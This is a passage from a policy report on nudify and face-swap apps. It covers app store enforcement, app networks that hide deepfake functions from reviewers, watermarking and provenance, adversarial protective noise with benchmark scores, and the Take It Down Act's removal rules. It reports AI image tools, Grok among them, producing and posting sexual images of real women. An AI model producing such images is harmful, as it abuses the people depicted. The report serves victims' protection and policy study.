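Daffalla and colleagues found no other warning sign that separated safe apps from unsafe ones, so the only way to tell was to try each app. An app's popularity, terms of service and privacy policy were all unrelated to whether it blocked nudity. The 38 apps whose terms required the consent of the people pictured were no more likely than the others to have a filter. Advertising was not a useful sign either, although 45 of the 155 apps encouraged users to swap faces with friends or family.

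Face swapping is a dual-use function, with both harmless and abusive purposes. Removing every face-swap app would take them away from millions of people because of what a few do. A safeguard inside the app would be much better, and here it is unusually simple. To make a nude image, the user has to upload a picture of a nude body, so the app can check uploads for nudity and reject those that contain it, without having to judge consent or recognise a face. Thirty apps blocked all four test pairs, which shows that small developers can do it. The filter would also block some lawful pictures, such as a friend's face on a Renaissance nude, but both stores already restrict nudity, so developers would lose little that the rules allow.

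Most developers could also add the check. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 sent the pictures to a server, so their models are hosted, and 17 processed them on the phone. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

Of the Android apps, 59% made nude swaps with all four pairs, compared with 80% of the iPhone apps. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.012). The researchers suggest that store rules may explain it, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule at the time of testing. If so, a written rule makes a noticeable difference but also needs enforcement, since more than half of the Android apps broke it. The two stores also attract different developers,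 which could account for some of the gap.

### Enforcement in 2026

Pressure on the stores was greatest in January, over Grok's images on X. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps, and Apple threatened to remove Grok. Both stores still carried both apps in late January, after X had announced its own restrictions.

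When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the iPhone and Android versions both blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photographs. Apple's threat may have contributed, but several regulators had opened investigations by then, so its effect cannot be separated from theirs. The improvement did not extend to every app that used the same technology. A Japanese developer's chat app, which sent its pictures to xAI for processing, produced a topless image from a plain request. The developer said he had not known Grok could do this, and he tightened the app's settings. Apple could have removed Grok's own app without affecting this one.

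In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google letters about 13 apps. By October, the test accounts for a 13-year-old could access 135 such apps. Letters like these, and the reports by researchers and journalists, can address only apps that an outsider has already found.

Apple changed its written rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the October findings. The new guidelines prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and require platforms that host user content to deal with such imagery, including AI-generated imagery. Apple also tightened its ban on "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", which covers apps that look harmless during review and become harmful later. Google told the group it had suspended the apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms.

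It is less clear what Apple's first change means for a face-swap app that can make abusive images but was not built for them. Daffalla and colleagues had recommended a clearer rule, that the stores reject any AI image generator without a safeguard against nudity. A reviewer could apply that rule by uploading a test picture, without judging the developer's intent.

### Clean search results and hidden functions

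In the second half of the year, ISD reported that by June the stores no longer showed nudify apps for the usual search terms. This seems to contradict an investigation described in news reports in November. AI Forensics, the nonprofit that had also tested image editors on Hugging Face, investigated a network of more than 400 apps and domains with hidden functions for making sexual deepfakes.

ISD's result fits what the Tech Transparency Project found in October, when both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This is an improvement on April, because a teenager who types the obvious word no longer gets a list of tools and an advertisement. But it shows only that the stores had blocked certain searches, not that they had removed the apps, which the October testers still found by searching for harmless phrases.

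AI Forensics started its investigation with the advertisements. Its report, Paul Bouchaud's *Advertised by Design*, examines an Android app that offered hairstyles and changes of outfit. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that people who installed it normally from the store got those features, while people who came through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement could see a different screen for making sexual images. Patel (2026) explains in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* that a server selected which version to show, based partly on where the user had come from. The researchers did not establish every condition that made the hidden screen appear.

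The researchers then used the settings of the websites behind the app to find others like it. They found 444 app records, but those apps were not all in the stores at once. On 11 September, there were 48 listings, 27 on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. The total of 444 is better evidence of how readily the network replaced its apps than of how many a person could install on a given day. Bouchaud believes one operator is behind all the apps and treats them as disposable. The researchers also found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the network's pattern.

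The 27 Android apps had over 350,000 downloads in total, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the other reports. This total is probably a better indicator of abuse, though, since many of these users had presumably just clicked on an advertisement for sexual deepfakes. It also excludes the apps that Google had already removed.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of reaching an app. Someone who searches the store and tests the results will see a working pet-portrait generator and move on. ISD's search could not have revealed the hidden network, and the Tech Transparency Project's tests would probably have missed most of it too. AI Forensics followed the traces of a single network, so its method cannot show how common hidden functions are across the stores.

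Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had then changed the website each app took its content from. Apple removed 19 of the apps after WIRED gave it the domains. Google had removed most of the apps in its store before WIRED contacted it, which suggests it had found them independently. WIRED was still seeing similar apps and advertisements appear as it finished its investigation.

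Apple's new rule against hidden features gives it clear grounds to remove such an app but doesn't help it find one. To do that, its reviewers would have to recheck apps after approval and open them the way a customer would, including through the developer's ads. Apple and Meta could also exchange lists of suspicious domains, since the apps and ads in this case were parts of the same business.

### How much leverage do the stores have?

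The threat of removal may be the stores' strongest power, because it can make a developer add a safeguard. After the January report, a Polish company whose clothes-changing app had over 10 million downloads told the Tech Transparency Project that it had strengthened its checks on uploaded and finished pictures in the Android version that same day. By the April report, two other apps that had made nude images in January, and a third that had made a video of a woman undressing, would produce only bikini pictures. Bikini pictures can still be abusive, and the group considers them a breach of Google's rules. But the worst output had stopped, and people who used the apps innocently could keep using them.

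In the October test, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on phones that already had them. Removing an app therefore mainly stops new users, whereas a filter on the developer's server applies to everyone who has the app.

Checking for safeguards would cost the stores little. Daffalla and colleagues spent about $7 per app on subscriptions, which a store would not have to pay for. Staff time would cost more, and the companies may worry about the legal risk to employees who make nude test images. The researchers suggest that legislators protect good-faith testing and that the stores regularly test a sample of apps rather than all of them.

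American law gives the stores little reason to do so. Section 230 largely shields them from liability for what people do with an app, and the federal duty to take down intimate images covers services where people share them, not app stores. In the European Union, the Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta on 2 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the four must explain how nudify apps reach people through their services and what they have done to limit this.

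The main limit on the stores' power is that any phone's browser can open a website without their approval. In Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026), Chad Steel argues that action by the stores may achieve little because many teenagers already know how to reach nudify services directly or through messaging apps. Steel led the survey of American teenagers that found unusually high rates. That survey is weak evidence, but nudify websites do have heavy traffic, and some customers pay for nudify bots with Telegram Stars bought through the two stores.

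As an invented example, suppose that apps from the two stores make 20% of all synthetic NCII, that compulsory filters stop 80% of the attempts on them, and that half of the people they stop use a website instead:

reduction = 0.20 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 8%

If apps made only 5% of the total, the reduction would be 2%. Nobody has measured the apps' actual share, and it can't be calculated from download totals. Nobody knows how many people would look elsewhere, either. A teenager who tries a face-swap app as a joke may well give up if the app refuses, but someone who clicked on an advertisement for sexual deepfakes already knows what to search for.

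## Watermarks in generated images and protective noise in photographs

Two measures act on the pictures themselves rather than on the tools that make them. A watermark is a hidden signal in a generated image that software can later detect. It does not stop anyone from making the image, so its value depends on what people do after detecting it. Protective noise is a faint disturbance that people add to their own photographs before posting them, in the hope that AI editors will fail to alter them.

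### How software hides and finds a watermark

Stable Signature, a scheme that researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria introduced in 2023, builds the watermark into the image generator. The developer first trains two small networks together. One hides a string of 48 bits (zeros and ones) in a picture, and the other learns to read the string, even after cropping or compression. The developer then fine-tunes the last part of the generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, until the second network reads the same chosen string in every generated picture. The watermark is too faint to see and extends across the whole image.

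To check a suspect picture, the reader extracts 48 bits and the software counts how many match the developer's string. In an unmarked picture each bit matches about half the time, as in a coin toss, so the usual result is around 24 matches. The developer picks a threshold τ and treats any picture with at least τ matches as marked. The chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked picture is then:

false-positive rate = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

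Here C(48, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k matches. The rate is about 1 in 3.2 million with a threshold of 41 and about 1 in 2,800 with a threshold of 36. A social network that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 31 of them at the higher threshold and 36,000 at the lower one. Real photographs may not behave exactly like coin tosses, so a developer also has to measure the rate on actual pictures.

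A high threshold makes the detector miss more marked images. If later processing flips each bit with a probability of 10%, a detector with a threshold of 41 still finds 90% of marked images, but if the probability is 20%, it finds only 23%. Ordinary compression may do little damage to a watermark, but someone trying to destroy it can do much more.

Signed provenance metadata is a separate record attached to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. The software that makes a picture records what made it and when, computes a fingerprint of the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if the picture has changed, the fingerprint no longer matches. Such a record is hard to forge, but a screenshot creates a new file without it, and many apps drop it when they re-encode a picture.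 A missing record is therefore not evidence of where a picture came from.

### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

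A voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Its drafters judged that in most cases no single technique is good enough, so signatories must generally give images and videos both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also:

- offer a detector free of charge, and open it to the general public if the public may see the images;
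- test whether the marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots and printing, as well as deliberate attacks;
- make their watermark detectors work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signal showing which detector to use.

The code requires low error rates but sets no numerical limit. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can report results from their own tests, which makes the results hard for outsiders to compare. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Those that committed to the rules for providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux.

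Whether the duty applies to open-weight developers depends on what they release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between an AI system, such as a finished image generator, and a model, which is one component of it. A free, open-source system has to mark its output, but a developer who publishes only a model does not have to provide marking, although the Commission encourages it. Users can disable a watermark in their own copies even when the developer includes one. Black Forest Labs' signature also does not bring watermarks to copies of Flux that people downloaded years ago.

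Anyone who modifies an existing system and offers it under their own name also becomes a provider, so the duty can apply to nudify websites, including those based outside the EU that serve customers there. But an EU ban on nudify systems took effect on 2 December, the day the transition period for marking ended, and under the guidelines, meeting the transparency rules does not make a system lawful. Operators would have to close their sites or change what they do to comply with the ban, and those who ignore it are unlikely to add watermarks.

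The AI Act separately requires visible labels on deepfakes, such as a celebrity deepfake in a company's advertisement, but it exempts private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The guidelines list making deepfakes and spreading them on social media among the exempt uses, so a teenager who posts a fake nude of a classmate does not have to label it, although other laws may punish the teenager. Platforms that only carry other people's images also have no duty under these rules, but the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and help users see them.

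These gaps matter because hosted services made at most about 36% of the source-labelled items on the 4chan board, by the rough estimate above. If only those services marked their output, at least about 64% of those items would have no mark, and any marks later lost would raise that share.

### Would a label help the victim?

Viewers need software to detect an invisible mark. The guidelines allow for this by treating a person's "first exposure" to the information as the moment when that person decides to check an image and opens a detector. A boy who receives a fake nude in a group chat is unlikely to do that, so the mark will affect him only if the messaging app checks the image and displays a warning.

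Experiments suggest that clear labels can help people remember which videos are fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people videos of Joe Biden, each labeled as real or a deepfake. Participants later correctly recalled the status of 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. General warnings seem to work less well. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which most people who were warned still could not tell deepfakes from unaltered videos.

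But the political experiment measured only whether viewers could separate true statements from false ones. For a sexual image, it matters more whether viewers forward it and what they think of the person shown. The Bangladeshi study showed that people can still blame the victim when they know a picture is fake, and according to the 2025 safety report, people often keep their first emotional response after learning the truth.

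An experiment on sharing gives another reason to doubt that marking images as fake would curb their spread. *Accuracy nudges* are prompts that encourage people to consider whether something is true before sharing it. In *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024), a preliminary study with Colombian participants, these prompts made people less willing to share false headlines but did not have the same effect on a deepfake video. The video was harmless and amusing, so participants may not have cared whether it was real. Someone who shares a fake nude as a joke may not care either, and someone who wants to humiliate the victim may find a fake just as useful. The evidence is thin because it comes from one video with no sexual content.

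Researchers could test intimate images more directly without showing any. They could describe an incident involving an invented colleague, tell some participants, chosen at random, that the picture had an AI label, and ask everyone whether they would forward the picture or still recommend her for promotion. Researchers would learn more about the harm from this than from another test of whether people can spot a deepfake.

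A mark may be more useful to a victim who needs proof. Under the code, a user can download a detection result as a signed file with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the image. The Australian woman with the sceptical manager could have shown him such a file if the pictures had come from a service that marks its images. To get it, she would have had to upload the sexual images to a detector. The code requires companies to delete uploads immediately after checking them, but many victims may still be reluctant to upload them.

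A watermark does not prove that the intimate content of an image is synthetic, because a genuine photograph can acquire one if someone uses AI to replace the background. The code encourages companies to record what kind of edit their system made, but does not require it. A negative result could seriously harm the person depicted, because a sceptical employer might take "no watermark found" as evidence that the picture is authentic. Detectors would need to show a clear warning that another AI tool could still have made the image.

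### Finding the image, tracing the service and deterring the maker

Watermarks are useful to platforms mainly because they can reveal AI images that nobody has reported, which hash matching cannot do. However, a watermark does not show whether the image is sexual, whether the person is real or whether she consented. A platform that prohibits all nudity can already use a nudity classifier, so the mark adds little. On a platform that allows pornography, moderators could prioritize images that contain nudity, a realistic face and an AI mark. They would still have to separate abuse from consensual AI pornography, which would carry the same mark.

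Watermarks are more promising for tracing the source of a picture, since victims can rarely tell which site made it. If a company's own detector finds its watermark, that points to the company even when the metadata is gone, and investigators could then ask for its account records. Watermarks could also show which company supplied the model behind an app. A watermark from xAI, for example, would have revealed its role in the Japanese chat app without help from the app's developer.

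The code does not require marks to identify users, for good reason. A 48-bit string has about 281 trillion possible values, enough for every account to have its own, but a hidden account number in every picture would also let a government trace a satirist. The code discourages privacy-sensitive information in metadata and limits what companies may keep in optional logs. A mark may also mislead, since an attacker can try to copy one onto an unrelated picture. Investigators should treat a match as a lead and look for confirmation in the company's records.

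When an image has no mark, investigators can use software such as Hive's detector, which estimates the source from the picture itself. The code's drafters call this forensic detection and considered it too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. It can still support a rough estimate of which models are common on a message board, but using it to accuse a particular company or person would be much harder to justify.

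Deterrence is the weakest of these possible benefits, because it requires the maker to believe that a mark will lead back to him. A student who uses a well-known chatbot under his own name might stop if the app warned him that the school or the police could trace the picture. A skilled maker on 4chan would instead use a model on his own computer. No experiment has yet measured how such warnings affect people who try to make synthetic NCII. An AI label alone would do little to deter someone who does not mind recipients knowing the picture is fake.

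### Noise that is meant to spoil an edit

Protective noise takes the opposite approach by changing the original photograph. It relies on a weakness of neural networks called an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that a person barely notices but that seriously misleads a model. The software has a copy of an editing model and looks for noise δ that makes the model's edit of photograph x as bad as possible:

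maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ η for every pixel value i

L measures how badly the edit fails, and η limits how visible the noise can be. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect L, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases L, and repeats this hundreds of times.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four such defences against nudification. PhotoGuard distorts the compressed version of the photograph that the model works with. DiffusionGuard causes a large error in the first step of noise removal, which affects all later steps. AdvPaint disrupts the parts of the network that connect regions of the picture to one another and to the prompt's words. DiffVax uses a separately trained network to add the noise in a single step, which is much faster.

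Earlier tests had found these methods more effective, partly because they used harmless edits such as moving a person to a new background. Two of the earlier test sets had 42 and 75 images. Researchers also scored success by how much the edited pixels differed from those in an edit of the unprotected photograph. But an edit can differ in colour and pose and still show the person naked, and Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between two standard measures of this kind and protection against nudity (−0.16 and −0.18).

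The new benchmark contains no real people, for ethical reasons. The researchers used Flux to generate 648 pictures of clothed adults, covering two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings, with three pictures for each combination. They protected the pictures and then had a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraw the body. Software measured how sexual the result was, how convincing it looked, and how closely the face matched the original.

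The main score combines a nudity detector with the share of visible skin:

DefenseScore = 1 − (N + E) / 2

N is 1 if the detector finds an exposed body part and 0 otherwise. E is the proportion of the body that is bare skin, from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means no detected nudity. The table gives the average score for each defence when it protected against edits to the body. In the first case the abuser changed exactly the region that the defence expected, and in the second a slightly larger region. The pictures were 512 pixels wide.

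| Defence | Exact region | 7 pixels larger | 15 pixels larger | 31 pixels larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only AdvPaint gave strong protection, and only when it had correctly predicted the region to be edited. In the same test, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection. DiffVax did somewhat better than none, but added clearly visible noise. People who post photographs can't know exactly which region a stranger will edit, and common editing software enlarges the region by default to smooth the edges. An abuser can therefore defeat the protection without skill or intent.

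Qiwei and colleagues describe every method as collapsing under these conditions, which is slightly too harsh on AdvPaint. They note that it scored 0.28 with the largest region, below the 0.49 for unprotected pictures, but the 0.49 was measured with the exact region. With the largest region, unprotected pictures scored only 0.11, so AdvPaint still made some difference. The difference was far too small to rely on, and the true one may be smaller still, because the noise sometimes made the software miss bare skin.

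Three of the defences also reduced the measured similarity of the face from 0.60 without protection to about 0.10. Synthetic NCII depends on the person being recognisable, but this score comes from face recognition software, which noise can fool more easily than it can fool a classmate. The abuser also still has the original photograph, and ordinary image processing can weaken the noise.

The benchmark used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old editing model that all four defences had originally targeted. Commercial nudify services use a mixture of models, including versions of SDXL and Flux. Noise made for one model usually works less well on another, so Qiwei and colleagues expect worse results on those services. Newer tools can also edit a whole photograph from a written instruction, without the user marking any region. The benchmark results are therefore probably close to the best that these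 four methods can offer today.

### Who would have to protect the photographs?

Even a much better defence would not protect photographs already online. A woman could replace the pictures on her own accounts with protected versions, but not the copies that others have saved, and an abuser needs only one. Schools, employers, sports clubs and friends also post pictures of people who have no say in whether protective noise is added. Many perpetrators know their victims and can take a new photograph themselves.

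People who add protective noise to a photograph also cannot update it in copies that others have downloaded, whereas a company can update a filter on its own servers. A stranger could save a photograph protected against the image-editing models of 2026 and try to alter it with a newer model in 2030. The noise therefore has to work against future models from the day the photograph goes online.

As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of the photographs abusers choose have protective noise, that the noise spoils 30% of the attempts on them, and that half of the people it stops succeed with another picture or another tool:

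reduction = 0.10 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 1.5%

If social networks added the noise automatically to every upload, many more photographs could carry it without any effort from users. But three of the tested methods need between 250 and 1,000 rounds of calculation for each picture, which would be expensive for a network that receives millions a day. The fast method, DiffVax, gave almost no protection once the edited region grew by seven pixels. Networks also compress uploads, so the noise would have to survive compression.

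Leaving individuals to protect their own photographs would also put most of the work on women and girls, who are the most frequent targets of this abuse. A victim who had posted an ordinary photograph might then be told that she should have protected it. An optional tool could still reassure some people if it worked and its makers were honest about its limits. Qiwei and colleagues conclude that no technical countermeasure of this kind is ready for use, so anyone who sells one now as protection against nudify tools is offering false security.

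## The Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours

When an intimate image is posted online, most victims' first priority is getting it removed. Before the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, no American federal law required a platform to remove such an image of an adult unless the victim owned the copyright. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the Act has two main parts, one creating new crimes of publishing intimate images and the other creating new duties for platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duties. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty to remove images has applied only since 19 May 2026.

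### What the law requires

Section 3 of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public if they mainly provide a forum for users' own content, such as messages, videos or games, or if they publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt. So are services whose operators choose most of the content, such as a film-streaming site with a comment section, unless they regularly publish such images.

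It is unclear exactly what this definition covers. *Take It Down Act*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the law can apply to a forum that is only a sideline for the company running it, and that nobody knows how broadly the FTC will read "service". *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) finds it unclear what the Act requires of AI companies that make image tools but don't host users' content. The removal duty concerns images "published on the covered platform", so it should apply to a fake nude that a chatbot posts in a public thread, but probably not to one that it returns to a single user.

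The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal law, which broadly requires exposed genitals or female nipples, or a sexual act. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini does not qualify, so the removal duty would not have covered many of the images Grok posted in January. The FTC says the duty covers "digital forgeries", which the Act defines as fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic images, so an obvious fake may not be covered.

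A valid request must be in writing and contain:

- the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person depicted or someone she has authorised;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact information.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) goes further, telling platforms that the law requires them to remove duplicates. FTC guidance for businesses adds that victims do not have to report each duplicate themselves. But Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the duty to look for copies among the points that remain uncertain.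 The Act also doesn't clearly require platforms to stop someone from uploading the same picture again after it has been removed. The FTC only suggests that they consider technology to prevent this.

A platform that breaks the rules faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC can seek them, because the Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that ignores a request.

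### How hash matching finds a copy

An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a platform that relied on it would miss any copy that another app had compressed. Platforms can instead use a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

Meta's open-source PDQ is one such method. The software shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey values and measures how strongly each of 256 coarse wave patterns is present in it. It writes 1 for every pattern stronger than the median and 0 for the others. To compare two of these 256-bit strings, h₁ and h₂, the software counts the positions where they differ:

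D(h₁, h₂) = number of differing bits

A common rule is to treat two pictures as the same if they differ at 31 or fewer positions. Unrelated pictures typically differ at about 128, so accidental matches are rare.

StopNCII, a registry that the British charity SWGfL runs for adults, lets victims start this process before they have found the image on any particular platform:

1. The victim selects the picture on StopNCII's website. Software on her own phone or computer calculates the fingerprint, and the picture stays on the device.
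2. The device sends only the fingerprint to the registry, which adds it to a list.
3. Participating platforms download the list.
4. Each platform calculates the fingerprint of pictures that users upload and compares it with the list.
5. When two fingerprints match, the platform checks the picture against its own rules, then blocks or removes it.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of people under 18, also called Take It Down, which is older than the law and separate from it. Harlan and colleagues list Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X as StopNCII partners. Participation is voluntary, and the FTC encourages platforms to share the fingerprints of images they remove with both services.

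A victim needs a copy of the picture to use either registry. Someone whose own photograph has leaked often still has the original, but the victim of a fake has to get a file that somebody else made, and she can't do that if she has only heard about it from a friend.

Matching also fails when the abuser makes a new picture instead of copying the old one. Suppose that a compressed copy of a fake nude differs from the registered fingerprint at 8 positions, which is close enough to match. The abuser then runs the same photograph through the tool again and gets a different pose, whose fingerprint differs at 90 positions. The new picture doesn't match, although a viewer would recognize the same woman. A much smaller change can also prevent a match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, warn that people can easily upload edited versions that bypass these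 filters.

A looser threshold would catch more variants, but with nudified images it could also lead the platform to block the victim's own profile picture. If the tool keeps the face and background and redraws only the clothes, the fake may be about as similar to the innocent original as it is to a second fake. Searching for her face rather than the whole picture would also find more variants, but it would flag her innocent photographs too and require storing face data on victims.

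### The first six months

There are no good figures on the law's first six months. Harlan and colleagues point out that the Act does not require platforms to report on these images in their transparency reports. Without knowing how many requests platforms receive, what share they accept and how long they take, outsiders cannot tell whether the 48-hour limit works.

In the week before enforcement began, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. In the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, he reminded them of the penalties and recommended sharing fingerprints. On 19 May the FTC opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid request or have no process for making one.

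Also in May, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their sites. This is an indirect way to act against nudify websites, since the Act prohibits neither making the images nor selling the tool. A company could answer the letter by adding a removal form and continue undressing people in photographs. A company that returns each picture only to the customer who paid for it might also argue that it publishes nothing. However, the FTC keeps its general powers against unfair business practices, and a warning under one law may lead to a case under another.

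Since then the agency has mostly explained the law to the public. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), from September, tells victims to file a complaint if the image is still up after 48 hours. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announced a December event for librarians. By early December, no FTC lawsuit or fine under the removal duty was publicly known. Investigations are usually confidential, and six months is a short time for one, so the lack of known cases is little evidence of whether platforms are complying.

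Harlan and colleagues provide the most detailed check on the platforms, but they did not measure how quickly content is removed. (Crockett also advises StopNCII and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative.) Between February and May 2026, mostly before the duty applied, they went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. All seven offered some way to report without an account. Reddit made the Act one of its main reporting categories, while X put its new "US Take It Down Act Report" inside a form about safety and sensitive content.

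None of the seven said clearly when it would make a decision or offered a way to ask follow-up questions. TikTok and X said they would hide a reported post from the person who reported it, but other users could still see it in the meantime. Some of this may have improved since May. FTC guidance now recommends that platforms give each request a number and tell the person whether they removed the image and, if not, why.

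### The 2024 test of X

The best evidence that a legal duty changes how platforms respond comes from a 2024 experiment, done before the Take It Down Act existed. Li and colleagues used AI to make nude pictures of five invented white women who looked to be in their twenties or thirties. They checked the faces with facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure none resembled a real person. They then posted each picture once from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

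The researchers reported half of the posts as copyright infringement and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They sent a separate report for each post and watched the posts for 21 days.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | None within 21 days |
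| Accounts suspended temporarily | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the 50 posts were not 50 independent tests. X removed all the reported copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of one another, which suggests that its staff or software handled them in batches. The two forms also differed, since the one for nudity required official identification, which is hard to provide for invented women, and the one for copyright required a street address and a link to the original picture. The posts averaged only about eight views each, so the results might not apply to an image that was spreading quickly.

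Copyright was a poor remedy for victims. The photographer owns the copyright, so a woman can claim it for a selfie but usually not for a picture a friend took. X also passed the complainant's name and address to whoever had posted the image, which could be dangerous if that person was a violent former partner.

In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of an image did not make X remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. The Act now requires platforms to look for such duplicates, and victims can request removal without owning the copyright. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, says in an interview with Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

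That is a fair reading of what X did in 2024, but the new law may not produce the same pressure. A copyright owner can sue, and a platform that ignores valid notices risks losing its legal protection. Only the FTC enforces the Take It Down Act's deadline against platforms, and it cannot pursue every violation. Until somebody repeats the test with X's new form and publishes the results, nobody outside the company will know how much has changed.

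### False reports and lawful images

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline, had campaigned against intimate image abuse for years but still objected to parts of this law. Its first concern, as Harlan and colleagues summarise it, is that the Act has no safeguard against false complaints, which makes it "highly susceptible to abuse". Someone who dislikes a sex educator or a lawful pornographic performer could falsely claim to appear in that person's videos or to act on their behalf. Unlike copyright law, the Act does not let the person who posted the material object and ask for it to be restored, and it does not penalise knowingly false claims.

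The incentives also favour removal. A platform that leaves up an abusive image risks a penalty, whereas one that removes a lawful image in good faith has legal protection, provided the circumstances made a violation apparent. As an invented example, suppose that a request has a 10% chance of being genuine and that the FTC would pursue one refusal in a hundred. The expected penalty for leaving the image up is then:

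0.10 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $53

Few posts are worth as much to a platform as the fine, and careful review costs money too. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that the fines encourage platforms to remove "anything that comes down the complaint line". Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US Law* adds that abusive requests could damage trust in the law, and urges companies to be more open about how they respond.

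Harlan and colleagues accept some wrongful removals for the sake of speed. They would have platforms remove an image as soon as the person depicted says she did not consent, then check the claim and restore the image if it was false. Removing a lawful picture for a few days usually does less harm than leaving an abusive one up for that long. This approach seems right for most private images, but it works only if the poster can appeal and somebody reads the appeal, neither of which the Act requires. The approach would also be a poor rule for newsworthy images close to an election, when a few days can matter a great deal.

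The initiative also worries about the exemption for sites whose operators choose the content. The exemption doesn't apply to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, which partly addresses the concern, but a site that publishes them occasionally could still qualify for the exemption.

### Private messages and the work left to victims

The Act exempts email but not messaging services, which the FTC lists among the covered platforms. But the provider of an end-to-end encrypted service cannot search its users' messages for copies of a reported picture. A recipient can still report a picture from their own phone and send the provider a readable copy. The provider could then argue that it doesn't "know" of any other copies and that searching for them is beyond reasonable efforts. The Act has no specific provision that settles this, and it is also debatable whether sending a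 picture to one person counts as publishing it on a platform.

Weakening encryption would let moderators examine more material, but it could make some of the people the law is meant to protect less safe. Harlan and colleagues note that Instagram recently decided to remove end-to-end encryption from its messages, which will allow more images to be reported. They also warn that women escaping a violent partner may depend on encrypted messages for their safety.

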